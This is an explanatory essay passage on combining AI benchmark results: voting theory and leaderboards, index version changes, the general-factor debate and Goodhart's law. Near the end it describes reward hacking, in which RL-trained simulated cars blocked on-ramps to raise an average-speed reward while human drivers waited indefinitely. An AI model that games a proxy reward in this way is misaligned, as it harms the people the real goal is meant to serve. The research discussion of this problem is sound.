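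Benchmark builders give up independence of irrelevant alternatives more readily than any other condition. A buyer who compares a fixed list of candidates once may not care how an extra candidate would have changed the ranking, but a company that advertises third place has more reason to care, because it could lose that place when a competitor releases a weak new model.

Zhang and Hardt (2024) used the theorem to study benchmarks with many tasks. According to Gordienko and colleagues, that work identified a trade-off between diversity and stability. If all tasks rank the models in the same order, adding a model can't change the order of the others, but a single task would have given the same ranking. Tasks that disagree add information, but their disagreement also allows an added model to change the order of the others.

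### Two ways around the theorem

The first way is to give up universal domain, the requirement that a rule handle every possible combination of rankings. Gordienko and colleagues argue that benchmarks don't need this because real criteria are related in systematic ways. For example, larger models tend to be more accurate and slower.

Rankings are *single-peaked* if the models can be lined up so that each criterion ranks one model first and ranks the others lower the further they are from it on either side. With three models, this is possible exactly when one of them is never last. On the subject of human aging, a GPT-4 version from November 2023 ranks first on accuracy, GPT-3.5 on time and a GPT-4 version from June 2023 on length. The June version is never last, so it belongs in the middle of the line. It beats each of the others by two criteria to one, and the full majority ranking contains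 no cycle. In the formal logic example, each model comes last once, so the rankings are not single-peaked.

If the rankings are single-peaked and the number of criteria is odd, majority voting always meets Arrow's other four conditions. Gordienko and colleagues define a setting as a set of models paired with a set of criteria. The rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects in 1,426 of 3,486 settings, or 41%.

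This is less encouraging than it looks. In 415 settings, the criteria were all versions of accuracy that differed only in how strictly they matched the model's answer to the correct one. Single-peakedness held throughout in 411 of these, but the rankings hardly differed. When the criteria included time or length, it held in only 33% of settings. Of the 83 model sets, 60 contained only three to five randomly chosen models. Single-peakedness became rarer as sets grew, so a public leaderboard with 50 entries is unlikely to show it.

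Majority voting can still be useful when the pattern is absent. Gordienko and colleagues recommend looking first for a consistent ranking, then for a model that beats every other, and then for a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Of 80 data sets from another collection, OpenML, only four fitted one of the patterns they studied, but 40 had a consistent ranking, another 21 had an overall winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 allowed a shortlist.

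The second way is to use the scores themselves. Arrow's theorem doesn't directly apply to a mean of scores, because it covers only rules that take rankings as input. A mean can't produce a cycle, and the order of two models depends only on their own scores. Rofin and colleagues checked this by starting leaderboards with two systems and adding others one at a time. Neither the arithmetic nor the geometric mean ever changed the order of the existing systems, while the Borda rule did so about eight times per leaderboard on GLUE.

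This only works if the scores are in comparable units. If points on one test can't be converted into points on another, a fair rule would have to give the same winner whatever zero point and unit each test used, and the impossibility result applies again. An index builder avoids it by choosing units and weights, which may be sensible but aren't determined by the data.

Some scores also depend on the other models in the test. AA-Briefcase ratings come partly from comparisons between the models' submissions, so a new model could shift the ratings of older ones. Artificial Analysis prevents this in its index by freezing each model's rating when it adds the model.

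### How an index moves when its tests change

Adding a model to a comparison doesn't change the other models' mean scores, but adding a test can. The Intelligence Index went through several versions between June and September 2026, and the scores of unchanged models fell by 8 to 15 points.

| Model | Earlier score | Score on version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 64.9 (version 4.0) | 50 |
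| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 (version 4.1.1) | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 (version 4.1.1) | 51 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 (version 4.1.1) | 53 |

The earlier figure for Fable 5 is from Artificial Analysis (2026) in June, and the one for Opus 5 is from Artificial Analysis (2026) in August. The other two earlier figures are from OpenAI's launch table for Astra. All the version 4.3 scores are from Artificial Analysis in September.

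Totals fell because harder tests replaced easier ones. Version 4.2 dropped the nearly solved GPQA Diamond and added GDP.pdf, which requires answers drawn from long professional documents and gives credit only if an answer meets every criterion. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Astra led GDP.pdf with 33.2% and Fable 5.1 scored 26.2%. The test has a weight of 10%, so it adds only 3.3 points to Astra's total and 2.6 to Fable 5.1's. The order also changed, with Opus 5 going from about two points ahead of Astra on version 4.1.1 to two points behind on version 4.3.

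Similar jumps have happened before. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie* reports that the top score fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 of the benchmark replaced version 3 in January 2026.

Version 5, published on 27 October, was the largest revision since then. Artificial Analysis revised three tests, removed three others and added two: Terminal-Bench-Science, which consists of research tasks, and FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether the maintainer of a software project would accept a proposed change. Coding and science each rose from 20% to 25% of the total. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and Astra followed with 57, four points above its score on version 4.3.

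This time the models' scores moved in opposite directions. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), had scored at least 42 on version 4.3. It scored 32 on version 5, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a Chinese news report. Artificial Analysis says the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. The 12-point gap counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although its developer had not yet released the weights. Among models with released weights, the best score was 32, which is 26 points behind the leader.

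The new tasks in version 5 probably explain much of the wider gap. IT之家 attributes it largely to private questions, which remove the advantage of training on public ones. That may have contributed, but the kinds of work tested changed at the same time. IT之家 also reports that the gap was most striking on two tests with public questions: HLE-Diamond, where Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% against 68% for Opus 5.5, and Terminal-Bench-Science, where it scored 34% against 63% for Astra. On FrontierCode 2.0, which is private, the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% and beat Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at 25.7%.

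Similar scores from different versions of the index can mislead. Fable 5 scored 64.9 in June, and PYMNTS reported in November that its successor, Fable 5.2, led the index with 65. A chart of the two scores would show almost no progress in five months, although Fable 5 scored only 50 on version 4.3. Raschka guards against this in his gallery of models by showing the index version and the date he copied the scores.

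### Publishing a few rankings instead of one

A single ranking sometimes fits badly because it combines groups of users who want different things. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) studied about 89,000 votes, covering 52 models and 116 languages, from Arena, a website where people enter a prompt and choose the better of two language models' answers. Arena turns such votes into one list by giving each model a strength score. The gap between two models' scores predicts how often one beats the other.

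The single list predicted the votes poorly. It gave the actual winner a probability of at least 70% in only 10.3% of votes, even though Moondra and colleagues had fitted it to those same votes. This is partly because Arena, by design, tends to pair models of similar strength. Preferences also differed between languages. Grok 4 ranked in the top five overall but last among votes in Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew.

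One proposal is a *portfolio*, a small set of rankings chosen so that most votes fit at least one of them. Researchers first fit separate rankings to groups of votes, such as those in one language or on one type of task. A ranking covers a vote if its prediction comes within a set margin of the result. A simple method starts with the ranking that covers the most votes, then repeatedly adds the one that covers the most remaining votes until coverage is high enough. Five rankings covered over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the single global ranking at the same margin. A similar portfolio of six models covered twice as many votes as the top six models in the global ranking.

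The 96% overstates how useful the five rankings would be to someone choosing a model. A vote counts as covered if any of the five predicted it, and nobody knows which one that will be until the vote is cast. For example, a ranking and its exact reverse would together cover every vote between two clearly separated models, but would give no guidance on which model to choose.

A portfolio is therefore useful only if users can tell in advance which ranking applies to them. Language is a promising way to match users to rankings, because users know which language they will write in before they choose a model. Rankings fitted to a single language or language family also predicted the votes in that group much better than the global ranking did, while rankings fitted to a type of task were hardly better.

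## Whether AI capability has one main dimension

An index builder's choice of weights matters less if the models that do well on one test also do well on the others, and mostly they do. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. A coding test therefore typically predicts how models will rank in mathematics almost as well as a second mathematics test does.

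These correlations are the best argument for a single score. If one underlying ability drives the results on nearly every test, a number that estimates that ability loses little information, and most disagreement between tests is noise. But scores can also rise together for other reasons.

### From intelligence tests to benchmarks

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general intelligence, *g*, explained this. *Factor analysis*, which grew out of his work, looks for a small number of unobserved quantities, or *latent factors*, that could explain why scores rise and fall together. In response, Louis Thurstone argued in the 1930s that a single factor hides distinct abilities, such as verbal and spatial skill. Many psychologists now put *g* at the top of a hierarchy, with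 broad abilities below it and narrow ones at the bottom. The first factor usually accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's test scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

A related method, *principal component analysis*, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between test-takers as possible. It then looks for a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. If every pair of K tests has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variation is

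share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

If five tests all correlate with each other at 0.7, the first principal component explains 76% of the variance in their standardized scores. A large first component is therefore another way of describing high correlations, not separate evidence for a general ability.

Early factor studies of language models disagreed about how many factors were needed. Burnell and colleagues (2023) fitted three factors (language modelling, reasoning and comprehension) to 29 models, but the fit was poor, as they had expected with so few models. Ilić and Gignac (2024) tried but could not fit separate abilities from a theory of human intelligence to 591 models. They settled on one factor that influenced every test, plus a smaller one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used principal components to predict how models would do on harder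 tasks. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a single factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | about 80% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because factor analysis excludes variation specific to a single test, while principal component analysis includes it. Still, every percentage in the table is higher than the usual figure for people.

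### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the most developed attempt to turn this common factor into a number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which deals with the problem that no benchmark stays useful for long. Old models score zero on new tests, new models get nearly everything right on old ones, and few models are tested on both. Ho and colleagues had 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible total.

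Their equation gives each model m one capability, C, and each benchmark b a difficulty, D, and a slope, α:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 2, the equation predicts 31% for GPT-4 and 79% for GPT-5. With a slope of 5, it predicts 12% and 96%.

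Fitting the equation takes several steps:

1. Put every score on a scale from 0 to 1. In the current index, Epoch AI also rescales multiple-choice tests so that random guessing counts as zero.
2. Drop models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, since they do little to connect one test to another.
3. Start every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1.
4. Adjust all of them together to make the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores as small as possible, with a small penalty for extreme values.
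5. Fix one benchmark, WinoGrande (a test of common sense), at difficulty 0 and slope 1. Without this step the scale would be arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged.
6. Stretch the result into a convenient range. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, with no maximum.

Two models' index values can be compared even if the models never took the same test, as long as results from other models link the tests. Epoch AI also publishes the curve for each benchmark, so a reader can convert an index value back into an expected score on that benchmark.

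The choice of benchmarks affects the weights, even though nobody sets them by hand. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without changing the questions.

### How well one number predicts the scores

Ho and colleagues compared the predicted scores with the actual ones. The average R², the share of the variation in scores that the equation accounts for, was 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. These are good results for such a simple equation, but they are somewhat inflated because Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to the same scores. Even at an R² of 0.81, the typical error is about 44% of the spread in a benchmark's scores (the square root of 1 − 0.81), which is a lot when two models are close.

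A better check is whether the index predicts something it wasn't fitted to. METR, a research organisation, measures a system's *time horizon*, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to predict the logarithm of the time horizon from capability, using about 60% of the models and keeping the rest for validation. The R² was 0.85, compared with 0.75 when predicting from GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 0.62 across the 18 benchmarks with enough data. The current index includes METR's time horizons, so repeating this check today would be partly circular.

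The equation also implies that, as long as all the slopes are positive, the model with the higher capability has the higher expected score on every benchmark. Two models can therefore look incomparable, with each ahead on some benchmarks, only because of errors in the prediction.

That claim fails where the errors follow a pattern. On the software-repair test SWE-bench Verified, the equation underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's score and overestimated Gemini 2.0 Flash's. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Random noise shouldn't favour one developer's models on coding and another's on images. Ho and colleagues accept this and say that a single number can't fully describe capability. They used one for simplicity, because few people had tried to combine benchmarks this way, and they suggest versions with several dimensions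 as future work.

### A second component, nicknamed Claudiness

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Greg Burnham, looks for what the index leaves out. Burnham kept benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, filled in each missing score from the five most similar models, and ran a principal component analysis. The first component had positive weights on all the benchmarks he lists, as we would expect if it reflected a general ability. But it explained only about half of the variation, much less than the shares in the table above. Filling in missing scores from similar models probably strengthened the common pattern, so the true share may be even lower.

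The second component gave positive weights to tests of office work and computer use, such as The Agent Company and OSWorld. It gave negative weights to two visual tests, VideoMME and VPCT, and to FrontierMath Tier 4. Burnham first took a high score to mean that a model was good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and mathematics. A colleague described the component as "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Anthropic's, and GPT-5 was at the other end.

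The statistical evidence for the second component is weak. When Burnham compared the sizes of his components with those from randomly generated data, it was only borderline significant. The errors on SWE-bench Verified and GeoBench are consistent with it, but they come from essentially the same data, so they aren't independent evidence. The pattern fits Anthropic's known focus on coding agents, which makes it more plausible. A similar pattern appeared in September 2026, when Claude Fable 5.1 was behind GPT-6 Astra on the overall index but ahead on software engineering.

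### Giving each model several abilities

The ECI works with whole-benchmark scores, so it can't show whether one benchmark mixes different abilities. *Item response theory* can, because it uses the right and wrong answers to individual questions. In its common two-parameter form, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a, the discrimination, is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. *Multidimensional item response theory* gives each model several abilities and each question a separate discrimination for each of them. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) sets out both forms. With two abilities, the second becomes

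P(correct) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b)

If a₁ and a₂ are both 1 and b is 2, models with abilities (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all have a 50% chance of answering correctly. A strong ability makes up for a weak one, as in an arithmetic mean.

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, applied this method to 100 open-weight models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Ai2 had chosen six of the benchmarks for general reasoning and ten for safety. The method had no information about this grouping, but in every repetition it found two main dimensions that matched the two groups.

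Some benchmarks measure something other than what their labels suggest. BBQ tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes, and developers usually list it under safety. Across the 100 models, BBQ scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the reasoning dimension and almost none with safety. One BBQ question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, and a model that loses track of who did what will get it wrong even if it doesn't rely on stereotypes about old people. WMDP, which tests knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, had a correlation of −0.89 with reasoning. Models earn points on it for not giving the dangerous answer, so better reasoners tend to score lower.

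Averaging such tests into one safety score would combine quite different things. XSTest, for example, checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests and whether it needlessly refuses harmless ones, and its scores depend about equally on both dimensions.

BenchMIRT is weaker evidence against a single number for capability. Its safety dimension mostly concerns which requests a model will comply with, which is a propensity rather than a capability. The six reasoning benchmarks, which include tests of mathematics, science and following instructions, all correlated with a single reasoning dimension at between 0.67 and 0.97, so one number summarizes reasoning quite well within this set. Ai2 also cautions that a different set of benchmarks could produce different dimensions, and that all the models date from March 2025 or earlier.

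The extra detail helps with some predictions but not others. BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of answers to questions that a model's data didn't include, compared with 70% for a simpler rule that used only the model's average on each benchmark. But the plain average was slightly better for ranking models by how well they would do on randomly chosen new questions.

### Adding people to the scale

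A single dimension fits much worse when people are included in the comparison. Most people get nearly full marks on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, but do little better than guess on GPQA Diamond. Many models do well on GPQA Diamond and poorly on ARC-AGI. Under the one-dimensional equation, whoever has the higher capability should do better on both tests, so the equation can't fit the results of both an average person and one of these models.

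A four-axis extension of the Epoch index from August 2026 tries to fix this. It treats nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as test-takers alongside the models, and uses multidimensional item response theory at the level of whole benchmarks. Its builders named the four axes after the benchmarks that depend most purely on each:

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Models compared with people |
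|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, visual physics puzzles | Probably above average adults, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every group of people |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software and freelance tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | Older, nearly solved tests | Untested for recent models |

Whether AI has overtaken people therefore depends on the axis. Four axes also predicted held-out scores far better than one. But the comparison included the people, whose results fit a single axis especially badly, so it doesn't show that the models alone need four axes.

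The axes also depend on assumptions. Only 6% of the possible scores existed, and the first runs of the analysis produced different sets of axes. The axes became consistent only after the builders added two assumptions, that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that a new release in a model family usually improves on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the groups of people differently, mostly on the agentic axis. The legacy axis may reflect testing habits more than ability, since the benchmarks that define it most purely have no results for models newer than mid-2024. It's fairly safe to conclude that one axis can't represent both people and models, but much less certain that there are four axes or that these are the right ones.

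Haznitrama and colleagues found a similar difference within a single task. They adapted a memory test in which the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid reopening empty ones. Eleven people scored an average of 0.90 from memory and 0.98 with a record of their earlier moves. The models always had the record, yet several scored close to zero on the hardest version with images. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when a text description accompanied the image, although the text added no new information. The main limit on people's scores was memory, while the models mainly had trouble using the information they were given. Haznitrama and colleagues' single factor does not capture this difference, because a factor describes only the differences among the test-takers in the sample.

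### Why scores can rise together without one ability

Krakauer distinguishes *psychometric g*, the statistical fact that scores rise and fall together, from *psychological g*, a single capacity that makes them do so. The benchmark results establish psychometric g for language models, but establishing psychological g requires a causal argument. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* makes the general point that a test measures an ability only if its scores vary because the ability varies, and a correlation between the two isn't enough.

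Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 how a general factor can appear without a general ability. Suppose there are 100 small, independent skills, and each test draws on 70 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 49 skills. If all the skills matter equally, the correlation between the two tests is 49/70, or 0.7, close to the median that Epoch AI found. The first component of five such tests would account for 76% of the variation, even though none of the skills is general.

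For AI models, release date is another possible reason that scores on different tasks correlate. In a hypothetical case, skill at mathematics and skill at writing are uncorrelated among models released in the same year, and each has a standard deviation of 5 points. If the average on both rises by 20 points a year, pooling equal numbers of models from three successive years gives a correlation of 0.91. Epoch AI makes the same point about its own correlations, noting that benchmarks covering a long period correlate more strongly because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

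Krakauer tested how much of the common factor comes from models improving over time. When he removed the straight-line trend over time from each of five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance across 19 models fell from 90% to 77%, so the trend accounts for some of the factor but far from all of it. Larger models also tend to do better at most things. Among 4,395 open models on 19 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, the average rank correlation between tasks falls from 0.64 to 0.48 after a correction for the number of parameters. What remains after either correction could reflect a general ability, but it could also come from better training data or from broadly skilled developers.

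Whether one dimension dominates can also depend on how analysts scale the scores. In the BIG-Bench Hard data, one factor explains 72% of the shared variation in the raw scores. Applying a logistic transformation to the same scores stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, and the two largest factors then explain 41% and 37%.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor is breaking up as models specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% among those from September 2024 onwards. But the later group contains only four models. With so few, the first component would account for roughly 60% on average even if scores on the four tests were unrelated, so the drop could easily be chance. Krakauer treats the figures for single periods as descriptive.

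His other evidence for specialisation is that after he removed the first component from five benchmarks, the remaining correlations were mostly negative, with an average of −0.24. That average isn't evidence of trade-offs, because when five tests count about equally in the component, what's left of each model's scores has to add up to nearly zero, and that alone forces an average correlation of around −0.25. Two positive correlations, one between competition mathematics and GPQA Diamond (0.59) and the other between school mathematics and short programming tasks (0.53), are better evidence of separate groups, though they come from only 19 models.

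Samples also shrink because of missing data. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) collected answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, but only 134 had valid scores on every question needed for the analysis of underlying abilities. In simulations, fast methods for fitting item response models could give unreliable rankings when the set of models was small or unevenly spread. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed a much larger sample of more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard, but still warn that total scores contain substantial measurement noise.

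Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, traces part of the problem to how people build benchmarks. Designers of psychological tests usually define an ability first, then look for questions whose answers depend on it, while benchmark designers mostly try to cover a skill by collecting a large number of questions. No collection can cover all of a skill like mathematical reasoning, because it is used in endlessly many situations. A factor drawn from such benchmarks describes what the collected questions have in common, so it can't reflect an ability that none of them tests.

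Burnham describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" one, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers pay to improve all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Burnham takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding agents didn't also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. He counts developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence, though such data might still improve models broadly.

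Training experiments could distinguish the two better than more correlations could. A laboratory could train copies of one model on a single narrow skill and see which other scores change. Burnham proposes finding an unusual benchmark that no developer has prepared for and checking whether its scores follow the general factor. Outsiders could run this test, but they don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure whether a benchmark is unusual.

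### What a strong first factor is good for

Some uses of a single score work whether or not capability has one main dimension. Someone tracking progress needs to know only that most scores are rising and roughly how fast. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the leading models grew by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. This would have been hard to see in an average of raw scores, because the tests kept changing. But their method is better suited to flagging a possible change than to proving one. In simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time.

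A strong factor also helps fill in missing scores. One adaptive method picks the most informative questions for each model and, after only 16 of them, predicts the model's results on 112 held-out tasks with an average error below 7 percentage points. This can save a lot of testing if the new model resembles those the method learned from. The predictions are most likely to be wrong for a model with an unusual mix of skills, which is also the model whose missing scores a buyer would most want to know.

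A single score separates models well when they are far apart. GPT-5 is about one unit ahead of GPT-4 on Ho and colleagues' scale, and few buyers would need more detail to choose between them. The score is much less useful near the top, where the ten best models in their data were within about 0.2 units of each other. Most buyers are choosing among models this close. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, a gap of 0.2 units corresponds to a difference of at most 10 percentage points in the models' results, which a moderate speciality in coding or vision could reverse.

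A system with a low score on the index may still have a particular skill. Epoch AI says that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own field. A regulator worried about one dangerous ability, such as finding flaws in software, therefore has to test for that ability directly, even in systems with an unremarkable overall score.

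## Why optimising a score distorts what it does not measure

A benchmark score describes systems that already exist, but developers also use it to decide what to build next. The argument that this harms the qualities outside the score has four premises:

1. The quality of an AI system has several dimensions.
2. The score covers only some of them.
3. Developers put their effort where it raises the score.
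4. Effort is limited, so spending more on one dimension leaves less for the others.

If all four hold, the unmeasured dimensions get too little effort, even if nobody cheats. Effort here includes researchers' time, computing power and training data. A developer can make real improvements in coding and still leave reliability worse than it would otherwise have been, because the coding work used resources that could have gone to reliability.

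### Four dimensions and 100 units of effort

Suppose coding, mathematics, reliability and clear writing matter equally, but a score adds up only coding and mathematics. Quality on each dimension is the square root of the effort put into it, so doubling the quality takes four times the effort. A developer has 100 units of effort to spend.

Putting 25 units into each of the four dimensions gives a quality of 5 on each and a total of 20, the highest possible. The score counts only coding and mathematics, so it is 10. A developer who cares only about the score puts 50 units into each of those two and nothing into the others. The score and the total are then both 2 × √50, or about 14.1, which is a 41% rise in the score and a 29% fall in the total.

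Most developers presumably care somewhat about the unscored dimensions too. Such a developer does best when an extra unit of effort would be worth the same to them on every dimension. If capability grows with the square root of effort, this makes effort proportional to the square of each dimension's weight. Weights of 2, 2, 1 and 1 therefore lead to effort of 40, 40, 10 and 10.

| Weight of a scored dimension | Effort on each scored dimension | Effort on each unscored dimension | Score | Total quality |
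|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as an unscored one | 25 | 25 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Twice as much | 40 | 10 | 12.6 | 19.0 |
| Five times as much | 48.1 | 1.9 | 13.9 | 16.6 |
| Only scored ones count | 50 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Going from equal to double weight raises the score by 26% and lowers total quality by 5%. The last step in the table raises the score by only 2% and lowers total quality by 15%. A mild preference for the score may therefore do little harm, but trying to gain the last percentage point could do a lot.

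The distortion comes from what the score omits, not from the use of a single number. If one total counted all four dimensions equally, a developer who cared only about that total would still split effort evenly among them. But publishing separate scores for coding and mathematics would not encourage developers to improve reliability, because neither score measures it.

### The teacher and the builder

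The argument comes from economics. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied a principal, such as an employer, who pays an agent to do several tasks. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to teach the basic skills in the tests.

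In the model, the teacher splits effort between basic skills (task 1) and higher-order thinking (task 2). The employer can measure only task 1, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of α for each measured unit. The teacher puts effort into each task until a little more would cost as much trouble as it earns. If the measurement has no noise, the best bonus is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on tasks 1 and 2. C₂₂ is how quickly task 2 becomes more burdensome as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much work on task 1 adds to that burden. If both tasks are worth 1 and don't affect each other, the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0 and the best bonus is 1. With the same values, if the tasks compete for the same hours, the ratio might be 0.5, which makes the best bonus 0.5. If they compete completely, the ratio is 1 and the best bonus is zero. If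 teaching the basics makes it easier to teach thinking, the ratio is negative. At −0.5, the best bonus is 1.5, more than the basic skills are worth by themselves. Noise in the measurement brings the bonus closer to zero, because the teacher dislikes pay that depends on luck.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that the best contract sometimes ignores a good measure. A homeowner can easily check whether a builder finishes on time, but can't measure attention to detail. Suppose that a job done without attention to detail is worthless, and that the builder will do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed fee and divide it as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for punctuality would then lead the builder to put all of their effort into meeting the deadline, so the best contract has no bonus.

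The proof assumes that people do some work without a bonus, which is plausible for builders and for researchers. The employer's control over incentives carries over less well, because no single employer sets the incentives of an AI laboratory, and a buyer who ignores a leaderboard can't make other buyers ignore it. Another of their remedies is to give tasks that are easy to measure and tasks that are hard to measure to different people. A laboratory could do this by keeping reliability work in a team that nobody judges by benchmark results.

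### Why a correlation seen beforehand may not last

Training a model for coding does not necessarily make it more reliable, even though models that do well on one test mostly do well on others. The four-dimension example shows why. Suppose three laboratories with different budgets all split their effort evenly across the four dimensions, and a fourth trains only for the score.

| Laboratory | Budget | Split of effort | Score | Total quality |
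|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 64 | Even | 8 | 16 |
| Second | 100 | Even | 10 | 20 |
| Third | 144 | Even | 12 | 24 |
| Fourth | 100 | Scored dimensions only | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Among the first three laboratories, the total is always exactly twice the score, so the correlation is perfect. The same rule would give the fourth laboratory a total of 28.3, but its actual total is the lowest of the four, although its score is the highest. The score predicted quality only because richer laboratories did more of everything. If all four later trained only for the score, the correlation would be perfect again, but reliability would be zero at every laboratory.

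This is an instance of *Goodhart's law*. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that such regularities can be real but depend on the institutions in force when the data was collected. The regularity in the table depends on the habit of splitting effort evenly. The law is better known as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits that version to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose paper *'Improving ratings'* (1997) is about the spread of audits in British universities.

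*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the link between a measure and a goal can fail. In the *regressional* case, choosing the systems with the highest scores also favours those that were lucky. If half the variation between systems' scores is normally distributed noise, a system that scores 10 points above average probably has a true ability only about 5 points above average. No imperfect measure can avoid this, but it usually does little harm because the higher-scoring system is still more likely to be the better one.

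In the *extremal* case, the link holds over the ordinary range and fails outside it, as with a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. The *causal* case arises when somebody acts on the measure. If students' results on two tests are correlated and a teacher trains general test-taking skill, both results may rise while the correlation falls. The *adversarial* case involves a second party with its own aims. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave her students test answers in 1989 to improve her own performance rating. The fourth laboratory did not cheat, but it also responded to an incentive by changing how developers divide their effort, which had been constant.

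The harm done by selecting for a high score depends partly on how common extreme measurement errors are. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises results on increasingly strict selection for a high score. Selection keeps helping if extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors. As extreme errors become relatively more common, selection becomes useless and eventually harmful, because the highest scores then mostly belong to cases where the measurement was badly wrong.

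Experiments with simulators have shown that optimising a score can undermine the true goal even when the two are strongly correlated at first. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to earn a reward. In one simulation, a few self-driving cars helped to regulate traffic among human drivers. The true goal was short journeys, but the cars were rewarded for average speed, which correlates with short journeys when people drive normally. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps, which raised the average speed by letting traffic on the motorway move faster, but left drivers on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

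The true result got worse in all five settings that Laidlaw and colleagues tried. In the traffic simulation it fell from −2,280 to −57,380. In a setting with language models it fell from 16.4 to 9.2, although the "true" result there was the output of a larger grading model. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) had reported similar results. In most cases where the true result got worse, the reward and the true goal were still positively correlated after training, and the correlation was negative in only one of four environments.

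Laidlaw and colleagues also proved a limit on how badly things can go:

true gain ≥ (reward gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

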